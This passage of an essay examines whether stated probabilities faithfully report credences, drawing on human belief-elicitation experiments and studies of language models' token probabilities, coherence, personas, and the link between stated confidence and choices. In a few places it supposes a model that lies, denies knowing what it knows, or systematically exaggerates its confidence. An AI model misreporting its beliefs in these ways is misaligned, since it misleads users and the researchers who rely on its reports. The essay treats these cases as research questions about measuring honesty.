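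In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had students play a game 60 times against the same opponent. Before each round, the players wrote down how likely the opponent was to choose Green or Red, and they earned up to 10 cents for accuracy under a quadratic rule. In one of the two roles, a player earned 6 points if both chose Green, 5 if both chose Red and 3 if they differed. If her credence that the opponent will choose Green is *g*, she expects 3 + 3*g* points from Green and 5 − 2*g* from Red, so Green is her best response whenever *g* is above 0.4.

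Players chose the best response to their stated beliefs almost 75% of the time. When Nyarko and Schotter instead used beliefs calculated from the opponent's past moves, only about 55% of choices matched. So the stated beliefs did help predict what players would do. But tossing a coin would have produced a match half the time, and a player who followed her stated belief in half the rounds and tossed a coin in the others would have scored 75%. The test also can't detect a misreport that leaves the best response unchanged. If the player with the 0.4 threshold says 50% when her credence is 90%, Green is her best response either way.

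People's choices match their stated beliefs less well in harder games. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) gave people 14 games with three actions for each player and no chance to learn from repetition. On average, people failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with the two thirds expected from choosing at random. They rejected the hypothesis that people's choices and stated beliefs came from the same underlying beliefs, even after allowing for random error. People seemed to think more about the opponent's incentives when predicting the opponent's move than when choosing their own.

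Perhaps, then, a player has no single view of her opponent that she uses both to predict the opponent's move and to choose her own. She may put herself in the opponent's place when the experimenter asks for a prediction, but look mainly at her own payoffs when it is her turn to move. Her prediction could accurately report what she thinks when she considers the opponent and still be a poor guide to how she plays, much as Juliet's sincere judgment is a poor guide to her grading.

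Asking players for their beliefs can also change the choices those beliefs are supposed to explain. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) used a lopsided game in which one player won $3.80 if she played "up" and her opponent played "left", 20 cents if she played "down" and her opponent played "right", and nothing otherwise. "Up" is her best response unless she thinks "left" is less than 5% likely. Forty pairs played 36 rounds without stating any beliefs. Another 46 pairs said each round which move they thought more likely, without being paid for their answers, and a further 46 gave probabilities under a quadratic rule.

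In Rutström and Wilcox's experiment, stating beliefs changed how the players with the lopsided payoffs behaved, but not how their opponents did. Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that the big prize draws players to "up" almost automatically, and that having to predict the opponent makes them deliberate. Nyarko and Schotter found no effect of asking, perhaps because nothing in their game was as tempting. Healy's survey found mixed results even for one kind of game, in which players contribute money to a common pot. Asking for beliefs lowered contributions in one study and raised them in another.

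Rutström and Wilcox also found that beliefs inferred from the opponent's past moves could predict play better than stated beliefs did, the reverse of Nyarko and Schotter's result. They suggest that much of the thinking behind a move is unconscious. A player may notice only that she is inclined to go "up". When the experimenter asks her for a probability, she has to estimate her own belief from that inclination and whatever else she can observe. Her answer would then be one among several estimates of her credence, as we would expect from Carruthers's theory of self-knowledge.

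### Noise in the choice or in the belief

Another possible explanation is that people know what they believe but sometimes choose badly. They get bored, press the wrong button or misjudge which action is better, and they do this most when the two actions are worth nearly the same. If this is right, the player can believe exactly the 70% she states and still make a move that doesn't fit it.

Alternatively, the belief itself may fluctuate. Friedman and Ward (2020), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people for their beliefs about the same game five times without telling them how any round had turned out. On average, a person's highest and lowest answers were 23 percentage points apart. The answers typically showed no trend, so learning doesn't explain the spread. Careless reporting alone doesn't explain it either, because a person's actions varied along with her answers.

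Friedman and Ward compared noise in people's choices with noise in their beliefs by calculating how often each person would have chosen each action with only one kind of noise. First they assumed that people always chose the best response to the belief they had just stated. Then they kept the randomness in people's choices but replaced their varying stated beliefs with a typical one. The two calculations came about equally close to what people did, so neither kind of noise alone seems to explain their choices.

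Wolff and Folli, in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, explain the noise in beliefs with a model of belief sampling. (An earlier version circulated in 2018 under the names Wolff and Bauer.) In their example, a colleague offers you a bet on your favorite football team. During the conversation you put its chances at 60%. On the way home you think about an injured striker and put them at 33%, although you have learned nothing new. On their model, you have a distribution of probabilities in your head that you can't inspect. Whenever you need a belief, you draw one value and treat it as your opinion.

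Take a player who should choose one action if some probability is above 0.5 and another if it is below. Suppose that her draws are equally likely to be 0.3, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 or 0.75. Their average is 0.6, which favors the first action, but one draw in five favors the second. If she draws once to choose and once more to report, her action fits her report when both draws are above 0.5 or both are below it. Writing ε for the chance of a draw on the wrong side, the probability of a match is

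(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

A match rate of 75%, as in Nyarko and Schotter's game, would need an ε of about 0.15. That rate also fits a player who ignores her belief in half the rounds, so match rates alone can't be used to distinguish her from a player who acts in every round on whatever she believes at the time.

Wolff and Folli therefore studied when people were inconsistent. In their main experiment, 55 people each had 24 chances to win €7 by choosing a different box, out of four, from the one an earlier participant had chosen. Before choosing, they saw the choices of between 0 and 360 earlier participants. About 68% of choices were best responses to stated beliefs, compared with 25% for random picks, and seeing more data didn't raise this figure overall. The figure tended to rise when the data agreed with a person's stated belief, and it fell when the data disagreed. Wolff and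 Folli say they built their model after seeing that more data hadn't helped, so the first experiment is a weak test of it.

The second experiment is better. In it, 58 people stated their beliefs, waited seven seconds and stated them again. Over six rounds, 43 of them changed their mind at least twice about which box was least likely. People were less likely to change their answer if their choice had fitted the first one. The model predicts this, because a stable answer and a choice that fits it are both signs of a narrow distribution. The wording may have encouraged people to vary their answers, because it described an interest in "whether estimates change over time". That could explain the frequent changes, but it less easily explains why people changed less when their choices had fitted their beliefs. In a third experiment, people who said they were more certain of their probabilities also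 acted on them more consistently.

Wolff and Folli assume that each draw is independent of the last, which is hard to reconcile with Friedman and Ward's results. If players drew afresh for every report and every action, a player who happened to give a high answer would be no more likely than usual to act on a high belief, but Friedman and Ward found that she was. If one draw served for both, reports and actions would always match, apart from slips, and they don't. Successive draws are probably partly dependent. Someone who recalls the injured striker will probably keep thinking about him until something else comes to mind, and until then he will affect both what she says and what she bets.

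On this view, whether a report is faithful depends on what counts as the player's credence. If it is the average of her distribution, 0.6, then four of her five possible answers are wrong, though she is sincere each time and has overlooked nothing that she could have inspected. If it is whatever value she has just drawn, every answer is right when she gives it but out of date by the time she acts. The first reading suits an experimenter who wants to predict her play over many rounds, and he can estimate the average by asking her repeatedly. Averaging wouldn't help with Nora's attitude to the horse, which was vague rather than unsteady.

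### Party loyalty in survey answers

Many people answering political surveys have a reason to want a particular answer to be true, while few people in these experiments did. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Either the two groups believe different things, or some of them are using the question to show support for their party.

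In 2015, John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber reported that paying people small amounts for correct answers and for admitting they didn't know sharply reduced the gap between the parties in answers to factual questions. The same year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that paying for accuracy shrank partisan differences in answers about the economy. Both groups concluded that ordinary surveys exaggerate how far partisans disagree about the facts.

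A survey that pays for correct answers may also need to pay for "don't know" to identify people who have hardly any view. For example, Dana and Dev both dislike the president and are asked whether unemployment has risen. Dana's credence that it has is 0.3, and Dev's is 0.48. Saying "yes" gives each of them satisfaction worth 10 cents, so without payment both say "yes". If a correct answer pays $1, "no" is worth 70 cents to Dana and "yes" only 40 cents, so she switches. For Dev, "no" is worth 52 cents and "yes" 58, so he still says "yes". If "don't know" pays 60 cents, he chooses that instead. An unpaid survey would have counted them both as believing that unemployment had risen, although Dana thinks it probably hasn't and Dev has hardly any view.

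But paid answers may not show what people already believed, either. Prior and his colleagues allowed that partisans might already have had the unflattering information or might have been able to work it out. If Dana had never thought about unemployment before, the dollar may have made her think about it. Her "no" would then be a new opinion rather than one she had been hiding, and her unpaid "yes" would have been more thoughtless than insincere.

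Paying people for correct answers can also lead them to give answers they don't believe. Someone who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures may still know the official figure and give it to get paid. A survey could check for this by asking separately what the official figure is and whether the respondent trusts it.

The paid answer isn't always the better guide to what people do, either. If Dana is deciding whether to quit her job, her considered opinion will probably guide her, because a mistake would be expensive. When she votes, being wrong about unemployment has almost no consequences for her, because a single vote almost never decides an election. The "yes" she gave without being paid may therefore predict her vote better.

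## What could count as a language model's credence

Almost everyone would agree that Dana has some degree of confidence, which her paid and unpaid answers may or may not match. A language model can also produce several numbers in response to one question, but philosophers disagree about which of them, if any, is its credence, and even about what the credence would belong to.

### Five candidates

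Suppose a researcher asks a model for the probability that Johannes Brahms outlived Clara Schumann, and the model generates "90%". This stated credence is the first candidate for the model's actual credence.

The second candidate comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible replies. If the researcher asks for a plain answer instead, those probabilities might be as follows.

| Reply | Probability |
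|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "Indeed" | 0.05 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| Other ways of disagreeing, such as "Not at all" | 0.05 |
| "Probably" | 0.08 |
| Replies that avoid the question | 0.12 |

Agreement has a probability of 0.60 and disagreement 0.20, so agreement's share of the two is 75%.

The third candidate is how often the model gives a particular answer. The researcher has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, repeats this 20 times, and gets "yes" 19 times, or 95%. Without the reasoning, the frequencies would settle close to the probabilities in the table, so counting answers would be a slower way to measure the second candidate.

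Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, used all three methods on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In one test, they gave the models explanations that reached the right answer by luck or bad reasoning. Confidence rose slightly when measured by token probabilities or repeated sampling, but GPT-4o's stated confidence fell on all three sets of questions, including from 92% to 83% on arithmetic problems. The methods can therefore give different results for whether a model's confidence rose or fell, as well as for how high it is.

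The fourth candidate is a quantity that a probe reads from the model's internal activations. A probe doesn't rely on the model's output, so it might find a credence that the model misreports. But a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones will use whatever in the activations best predicts the difference, which need not be a credence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) points out that such a probe could even track desires, if their strength happened to correlate with the truth.

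The last candidate is whatever state best explains the model's choices, as theories that tie credence to action would suggest. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer such a state from models' outputs and conclude that describing highly capable models as having beliefs is useful.

### Counting "yes" against "no"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a version of the second candidate. They start from what they call the Minimal Assent Connection, the idea that the more strongly a model believes *p*, the more probable "yes" is as its reply to "Is it the case that *p*?" They then make two corrections. The probability of "yes" alone (0.55 for Brahms) is too low, because the model might agree in other words, so they add up all the ways of agreeing and get 0.60. That is still too low, because some of the probability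 goes to replies that avoid the question. They therefore divide by the total for agreement and disagreement, a step known as renormalization. If *as* is the probability of agreeing and *ds* the probability of disagreeing,

cr(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

A researcher who can't list every way of agreeing can approximate this by counting only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.55/0.70, or about 79%.

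Renormalization works well if the model's reasons for avoiding the question are unrelated to its answer, which isn't always the case. Suppose a model would reply "yes" to "Is my poem good?" 50 times in 100 and "no" the other 50, but post-training has turned 40 of the noes into polite evasions. Renormalizing the remaining 50 yeses and 10 noes gives 83% for "yes" instead of 50%. Polls are skewed in the same way when people with one opinion are more likely to hang up.

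Hofweber and colleagues also leave out replies such as "I doubt that", because they want to test whether a model's hedging matches its credence, and that is harder if the hedges help define the credence. Leaving them out gives odd results when hedged replies are common. If "probably not" has a probability of 0.90, "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.04, the formula gives a credence of 60%, although nearly every reply leans toward no. Keeling and Street make a related objection to renormalization. They argue that "probably" expresses an attitude to the question just as "yes" does, but there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. They add that the probabilities can change when a researcher rewords the question without changing its meaning, so any such formula arbitrarily favors one wording.

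The formula gives a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues don't think every model has beliefs for it to measure. In their view, a belief is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are defective only if they predict text badly, so they aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. Post-training that rewards truthful answers may turn some of these states into beliefs.

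They describe what they measure as "revealed belief" and accept that the method won't work for a model that can lie, which is a serious limit for anyone interested in faithfulness. The formula can show that the model's stated 90% about Brahms is 15 points too high, but not that the yes-or-no answers are misleading, because it calculates the credence from those answers. If post-training taught a model to deny knowing something it knew, the formula would treat the denials as the model's beliefs.

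### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street have doubts about all the methods that rely on a model's output. Their paper defends three claims, about what researchers mean by a model's credence, whether such credences exist, and whether anyone can measure them.

The first is semantic. Keeling and Street think that when researchers write that a model is 75% confident of something, they generally mean it literally. Researchers attribute credences to models about all sorts of things, whereas shorthand for token probabilities would cover only which words come next. The researchers' stated aim is to make models honest about their own confidence, which doesn't fit with meaning only that they can get usefully calibrated numbers out of the model. Some even warn that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, which would be an odd worry if calibration were all they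 wanted.

The metaphysical claim is that models may plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street set aside what models say about their own confidence, because models learn to mimic human language and may produce it very differently from people. They see more promise in the argument that credences would explain what models can do, such as navigating a simulated place using only text. But statistical patterns in language might also explain these abilities. Probes give some support, since they show that activations carry information about what is true, but this doesn't establish that a model attaches a degree of confidence to each proposition.

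The epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not detect them, so most statements about models' credences could be false.

1. A report directly indicates a credence only if some mechanism ensures that the credence shows up in the report.
2. Software draws the model's report at random from several that it could have drawn.
3. So even if the model has a credence, it is a matter of chance whether the report matches it.
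4. So the report doesn't directly indicate the credence.

### Whether averaging solves the problem

The first premise is too strict about what counts as an indicator if "ensures" leaves no room for error, because a bathroom scale with a small random error still indicates a person's weight. If a model outputs "90%" in 98 runs out of 100, chance has very little effect on the report. A researcher can even remove the chance by setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most probable token, but that gives no new reason to believe that the model's credence is 90%. So randomness doesn't seem to be the main problem.

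People's reports also vary from one time to the next, as they did in Friedman and Ward's experiment. Keeling and Street allow that a single report may be unreliable for people too, and they consider whether the pattern over many runs would be more reliable.

One difficulty is that the pattern depends on settings that the user chooses. If a reply has probability *p* at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "yes" becomes

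0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94,

and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 0.67. Another common setting discards the less probable tokens before the draw, and could eliminate "no" entirely. Keeling and Street think there is a reasonable answer to this, which is to use the temperature from training, typically 1, and discard nothing. Averages of stated credences are less sensitive anyway. If the model generates "70%" with probability 0.6 and "90%" with probability 0.4, the average report is 78%, and it stays between 76% and 79% at the other two temperatures.

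Averaging therefore deals with the randomness, but, as Keeling and Street say, it gives no reason to think that a credence would show up in the distribution of answers at all. If Hilde is reading out a colleague's forecasts, the average of 100 announcements is a very good estimate of what the colleague believes rather than what Hilde believes.

With yes-or-no answers, there is a particular reason to doubt that a model's probability of saying "yes" is its credence. Someone who is 75% confident that Brahms outlived Schumann, and who wants to be right, should answer "yes" every time, because she then expects to be right 75% of the time. If she answered "yes" three quarters of the time and "no" otherwise, she would expect to be right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers also favors the first policy, so it would push the probability of "yes"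 toward 1 whether the model's credence was 0.6 or 0.99. The 95% in the Brahms example could therefore have come from either of those credences.

### Incoherent answers

Perhaps a set of numbers has to obey the axioms of probability, at least roughly, to count as credences. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this on four models, including GPT-4, with 24 pairs of future events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked about each event and each combination separately. Coherent answers satisfy equations such as

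P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

None of the models gave fully coherent answers, though the larger models made smaller errors. The errors followed the same pattern as people's and were larger in equations where more terms are added than subtracted.

Oddly enough, coherent credences could produce these errors. Zhu and Griffiths favor an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, which psychologists developed for people. It assumes an underlying set of coherent probabilities. To answer a question, a person draws a few samples from the relevant probability and adjusts the result toward 50%. If θ is the underlying probability, *N* the number of samples and β the strength of the adjustment, the average answer is

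(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β).

With *N* = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities of A, of B without A, and of A or B are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, which satisfy the equation. The average answers will be 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, so the left side of the equation will be 0.10 instead of 0. If the underlying probabilities are the credences, 26% is an unfaithful report of a credence of 20%. But Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who answered 50% to everything would produce a similar pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that coherent credences underlie the answers.

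More recent models do much better, though not all of them. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven on the law of total probability. In one kind of question, the model reads reports about some claim, along with the past record of the source. Suppose it gives a 60% probability that the source is careful, and puts the claim at 90% if the source is careful and 40% if not. It should then give the claim itself

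0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%.

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were off by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and some other models were further off. Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate answers that changed with the wording from answers that stayed inconsistent. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error, but GLM's came mostly from answers that changed with the wording, so averaging them would reduce it. Gemini's error persisted across wordings and was equivalent to about 7 points near the middle of the scale.

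Good scores on such a test don't prove that a model has credences either. All seven models were nearly coherent on the artificial problems that stated every probability, but a calculator can solve such problems by arithmetic without having credences. When a model is incoherent, the test doesn't show whether its direct answer or the answers that should add up to it are unfaithful.

Other tests suggest that coherence depends heavily on the rule being tested. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models never committed the conjunction fallacy, a well-known human mistake in which a combination of two events is given a higher probability than one of the events alone. But on a less familiar test, all five moved their probabilities in the wrong direction in about 30% of cases when a stated quantity changed. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning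 in humans and GPT-5*, note that models may succeed by avoiding specific pitfalls rather than through real competence with probabilities. Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence in practice. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, even under methods that appeared well calibrated.

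Matta and colleagues conclude that models' current confidence estimates can't be read as coherent probabilities, but it doesn't follow that models lack credences. In one case from *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a model separately estimated the probability of each of three labels, exactly one of which was correct, and its estimates added up to 1.14 on average. People's estimates also tend to add up to more than 1 when they judge possibilities one by one, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster can't be irrational because it has no beliefs. On their account, a model whose credences in *p* and not-*p* don't add up to 1 is more like the person.

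People also give incoherent answers, which removes an objection to attributing credences to language models but isn't evidence that models have them. We have plenty of other evidence that people have beliefs, including how they plan and what they do, so incoherent answers to a questionnaire hardly count against it. The dispute about models is over whether comparable evidence exists. On views like Lewis's, severe enough incoherence would also count against having beliefs, because no assignment of beliefs would then make much sense of the behavior.

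### Who would hold the credence

Potash used separate conversations so that no answer could influence another. That makes sense if the same believer gives all the answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests for coherence both across separate conversations and within a single one, which it treats as the weaker requirement. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends keeping the model in one role throughout, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across roles.

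One candidate for the believer is the trained model, meaning the network with its particular weights. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, David Chalmers rejects this candidate because the model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who start from interpretationism, agree that no simple set of beliefs and desires predicts everything a model does. The hardware is no better a candidate, because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once.

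The remaining candidate is the single conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the "virtual instance", which is one model running on one conversation. If a service switches models partway through, the same entity continues on Chalmers's view, but a new one takes over on theirs. Their reason is that a model stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to produce later tokens. For example, researchers found that a Claude model had represented the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the line ending in that word. A new model would get the text so far but not this stored plan, so it might finish the line differently.

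If each conversation is a separate believer, averaging answers from 20 conversations is a bit like polling 20 people, except that the runs are essentially the same until the software draws the first token. One-word answers therefore give information about a single shared state, while answers that each follow a page of reasoning may come from states that have diverged.

Even one conversation may contain more than one believer. Models adopt personas, which are stable characters with their own values and apparent beliefs, and a long conversation can move a model from one to another. Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation to draw a model away from its usual assistant persona. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then shifted only the stored results from its earlier replies toward the assistant persona, and it called itself a "language model"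 every time. They also cite evidence that the direction in a model's activations that distinguishes true claims from false ones depends on the persona.

Suppose a model says early in a conversation that there is a 1% chance the Moon landings were faked, and says 70% after its persona changes. If the believer is the virtual instance, it has changed its mind. If each persona in a conversation is a separate believer, as on one view that Beckmann and Butlin take seriously, both reports may be faithful. On another of their views, a persona is the same believer in every conversation where it appears. The model may also be only playing a part, in which case the 70% would be like an actor's line. A probe might be able to show this, since Beckmann and Butlin report that when models play historical figures, the models' internal representations of what is true stay largely intact.

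Beckmann and Butlin think none of these views is easy to dismiss. The case against the persona views is that a new persona keeps access to everything stored under the old one. Phineas Gage's character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head, but he kept his memories, and most people would say he was still the same man.

Others doubt that there is any lasting believer. Jonathan Birch argues that too little connects one step of the computation to the next, and he calls the character we seem to talk to a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results of earlier steps carry far more forward than the transcript does. A more general sceptical view is that language models are a technology for passing on what people have written, and have no more beliefs than a library does. Hofweber and colleagues admit that we can learn from something that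 has no beliefs, as when we learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow.

If the sceptics are right, the model's 90% about Brahms can be accurate or inaccurate, and numbers like it can be well calibrated, but it can't be faithful or unfaithful. Chalmers tries to avoid this dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if we can interpret its behavior as that of a believer. If we extended this idea to degrees of confidence, a researcher could ask whether 90% fits the rest of the model's behavior without deciding whether the model really believes anything. We would also choose the last of the five candidates, because a quasi-credence is the degree of confidence that best makes sense of what the model does.

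## Whether a model's stated probabilities predict its choices

Suppose a researcher gives a language model a patient's age, weight and medical history, and the model puts the probability of kidney disease at 30%. In a separate conversation about the same patient, the researcher tells it to order a test if the probability is at least 20%, and it orders one. One such match could easily be luck. If the model's stated probabilities matched its choices across hundreds of patients and many kinds of decision, it would be reasonable to explain both its stated probability and its choices for each patient by a single degree of confidence. On Chalmers's view, the model would then have something like a quasi-credence.

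### One number behind sixteen outputs

Smolin and Wilder tested this explanation on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models judged from survey records whether patients had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they read descriptions of social science experiments and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

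Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a probability as a number, two asked the model to pick from five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Of those 13, one was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 used four probability thresholds, each worded in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, the model might be told to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, told that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The bet is worth taking when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 0.2, so all three wordings should lead to the same decision.

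Smolin and Wilder's statistical model gives each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

β has to be positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. The threshold is the value of *z* at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the model switches there. With a threshold of 0.2 and a β of 3, a model would order the test 83% of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 8% of the time when *z* is 0.1. With a β of 0.5, the figures would be 57% and 40%, so the belief would hardly guide the decision.

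For the stated probability, they assume that

report ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ),

which means that reports vary around an average of *z*, and vary less when φ is larger.

They set aside a fifth of the cases and estimated these quantities on the rest. For each case they had set aside, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the answers. They measured how often the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models scored much lower, roughly in line with their general capability. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

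The predictions for the most capable language models also remained accurate on a wording or domain that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the statistical model. This matters because a flexible enough statistical model can match almost any behavior it was fitted to.

In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from the full set of outputs. For example, if the full set raised the score from 0.5 to 0.9, the stated probability alone would raise it to at least 0.86.

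### Why a high score can hide a misreport

Scores based on ranking can't detect steady exaggeration. If Hilde always announced a chance of rain 20 points above her credence, her announcements would still put the days in the right order, and an observer could learn to predict her choices from them.

Smolin and Wilder's scale doesn't solve this problem, because they assume that *z* equals the average stated probability. Suppose a model always acts on its credences but reports double their value, at least for unlikely events. If told to test patients at 20%, it would start testing at a credence of 20%, which it would report as 40%, so the fitted threshold would be 40%. The researchers would see that this differs from the 20% in the instructions, but they couldn't tell whether the model overstates its credences or is reluctant to order tests.

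The fitted thresholds are therefore better evidence of faithfulness than the 90% figure. Smolin and Wilder plotted them for three models. Those of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, were close to the thresholds in the instructions under all three wordings. The weaker models' thresholds varied with the wording and were often higher for bets. When the fitted thresholds match the instructed ones, the reports and choices are on the same scale, and a misreport could stay hidden only if an equal error in the decisions canceled it out.

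Another kind of mismatch occurs when a model's choices carry information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill but orders tests for only half of them. If the tested patients turn out to be ill more often, the choices help predict who is ill when the stated probability doesn't. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) proved that this can't happen if the 30% is the model's actual belief and the model chooses in an approximately rational way, whatever its goals. In four medical settings, they found that models' choices did carry extra information, but only a little in the strongest models. A model that consistently exaggerates would also pass this test, because if it always says 40% when it believes 20%, its belief can still be worked out from its report.

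A model's stated probabilities might also agree with its choices because both respond to the same facts, without any belief connecting them. Nearly anyone would give a 75-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure a higher probability of kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old, and would be quicker to test the older patient. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses for a similar reason. Here, the equivalent check would be to see whether a second model's probabilities predict the first model's choices just as well.

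### How the belief changes during reasoning

One of Smolin and Wilder's experiments partly addresses this worry, because it holds the facts of each case fixed. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case they sampled five pieces of reasoning, and five stated probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

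They then collected all 16 outputs after each piece of reasoning. Outputs generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. The patient's record was identical in both conditions, so outputs that follow the same reasoning must share something that arises during it. Predictions across different pieces of reasoning were usually better than chance too, which could reflect the facts of the case or views the model acquired in training.

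The shared factor may simply be a sentence in the reasoning, such as "this patient is at fairly low risk", that the later outputs follow. In the main experiment, too, every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could write down an estimate and then apply the rule to it. A choice made this way does depend on the estimate, but the result may not carry over to decisions a model makes without writing anything down first.

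Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They show that the most capable models act as if they had degrees of belief about yes-or-no questions, in tasks with a single decision. But many beliefs concern more open-ended questions and change over time. Someone planning a roof, for example, has expectations about how many weeks it will take and what might delay it, and adjusts them as the work goes on.

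### Deciding whether to answer

A model can also act on its confidence by declining to answer a question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a four-phase experiment with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

1. The models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and rescaled it to be calibrated. Separately, they showed each model its answer and had it choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
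2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal activations while it was choosing.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The rescaled token probability from the first phase predicted these choices much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and abstain when this probability was about 77%. Its abstention rate changed only gradually around that point, and the probability left most of the variation in its choices unexplained.

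In the third phase, the researchers took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with a large gap between the probability of its answer and that of abstaining, and 25 with a small gap. They averaged Gemma's activations over each group and took the difference between the two averages. They then added or subtracted this difference to or from its activations while Gemma answered new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest setting in one direction and 7% at the strongest setting in the other.

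This shows that these activations affect the choice. Kumaran and colleagues present it as evidence that confidence causes abstention, but the groups differed partly in how probable abstaining was, so the researchers may have been adjusting a tendency to abstain instead of confidence in the answer. Their further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining toward the real answers. That analysis has the same weakness. Gemma abstained whenever abstaining was the most probable option, so the shift in probabilities is very close to the choices it is supposed to explain.

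The fourth phase allows a check on scale. If GPT-4o followed the instructions exactly and its rescaled token probability were its credence, a confidence of 80% would put it on the borderline when the stated threshold was 80%. The fitted borderline was instead at a threshold of about

1.80 × 80 − 97.6 = 46%.

GPT-4o abstained half the time even when its confidence was 34 points above the required level. As with the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, its confidence helped predict its choices but was on a different scale from the confidence those choices implied.

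The most direct evidence about stated credences comes from the ratings on the ten levels of confidence. These ratings were worse than the rescaled token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models they helped predict abstention even after controlling for the token probabilities. We would expect this if the ratings partly express a confidence that the model acts on, even when that confidence is misplaced. Joan's forecasts likewise matched what she acted on but not how often it rained. Kumaran (2026) argues for such a view of models' reports in general in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

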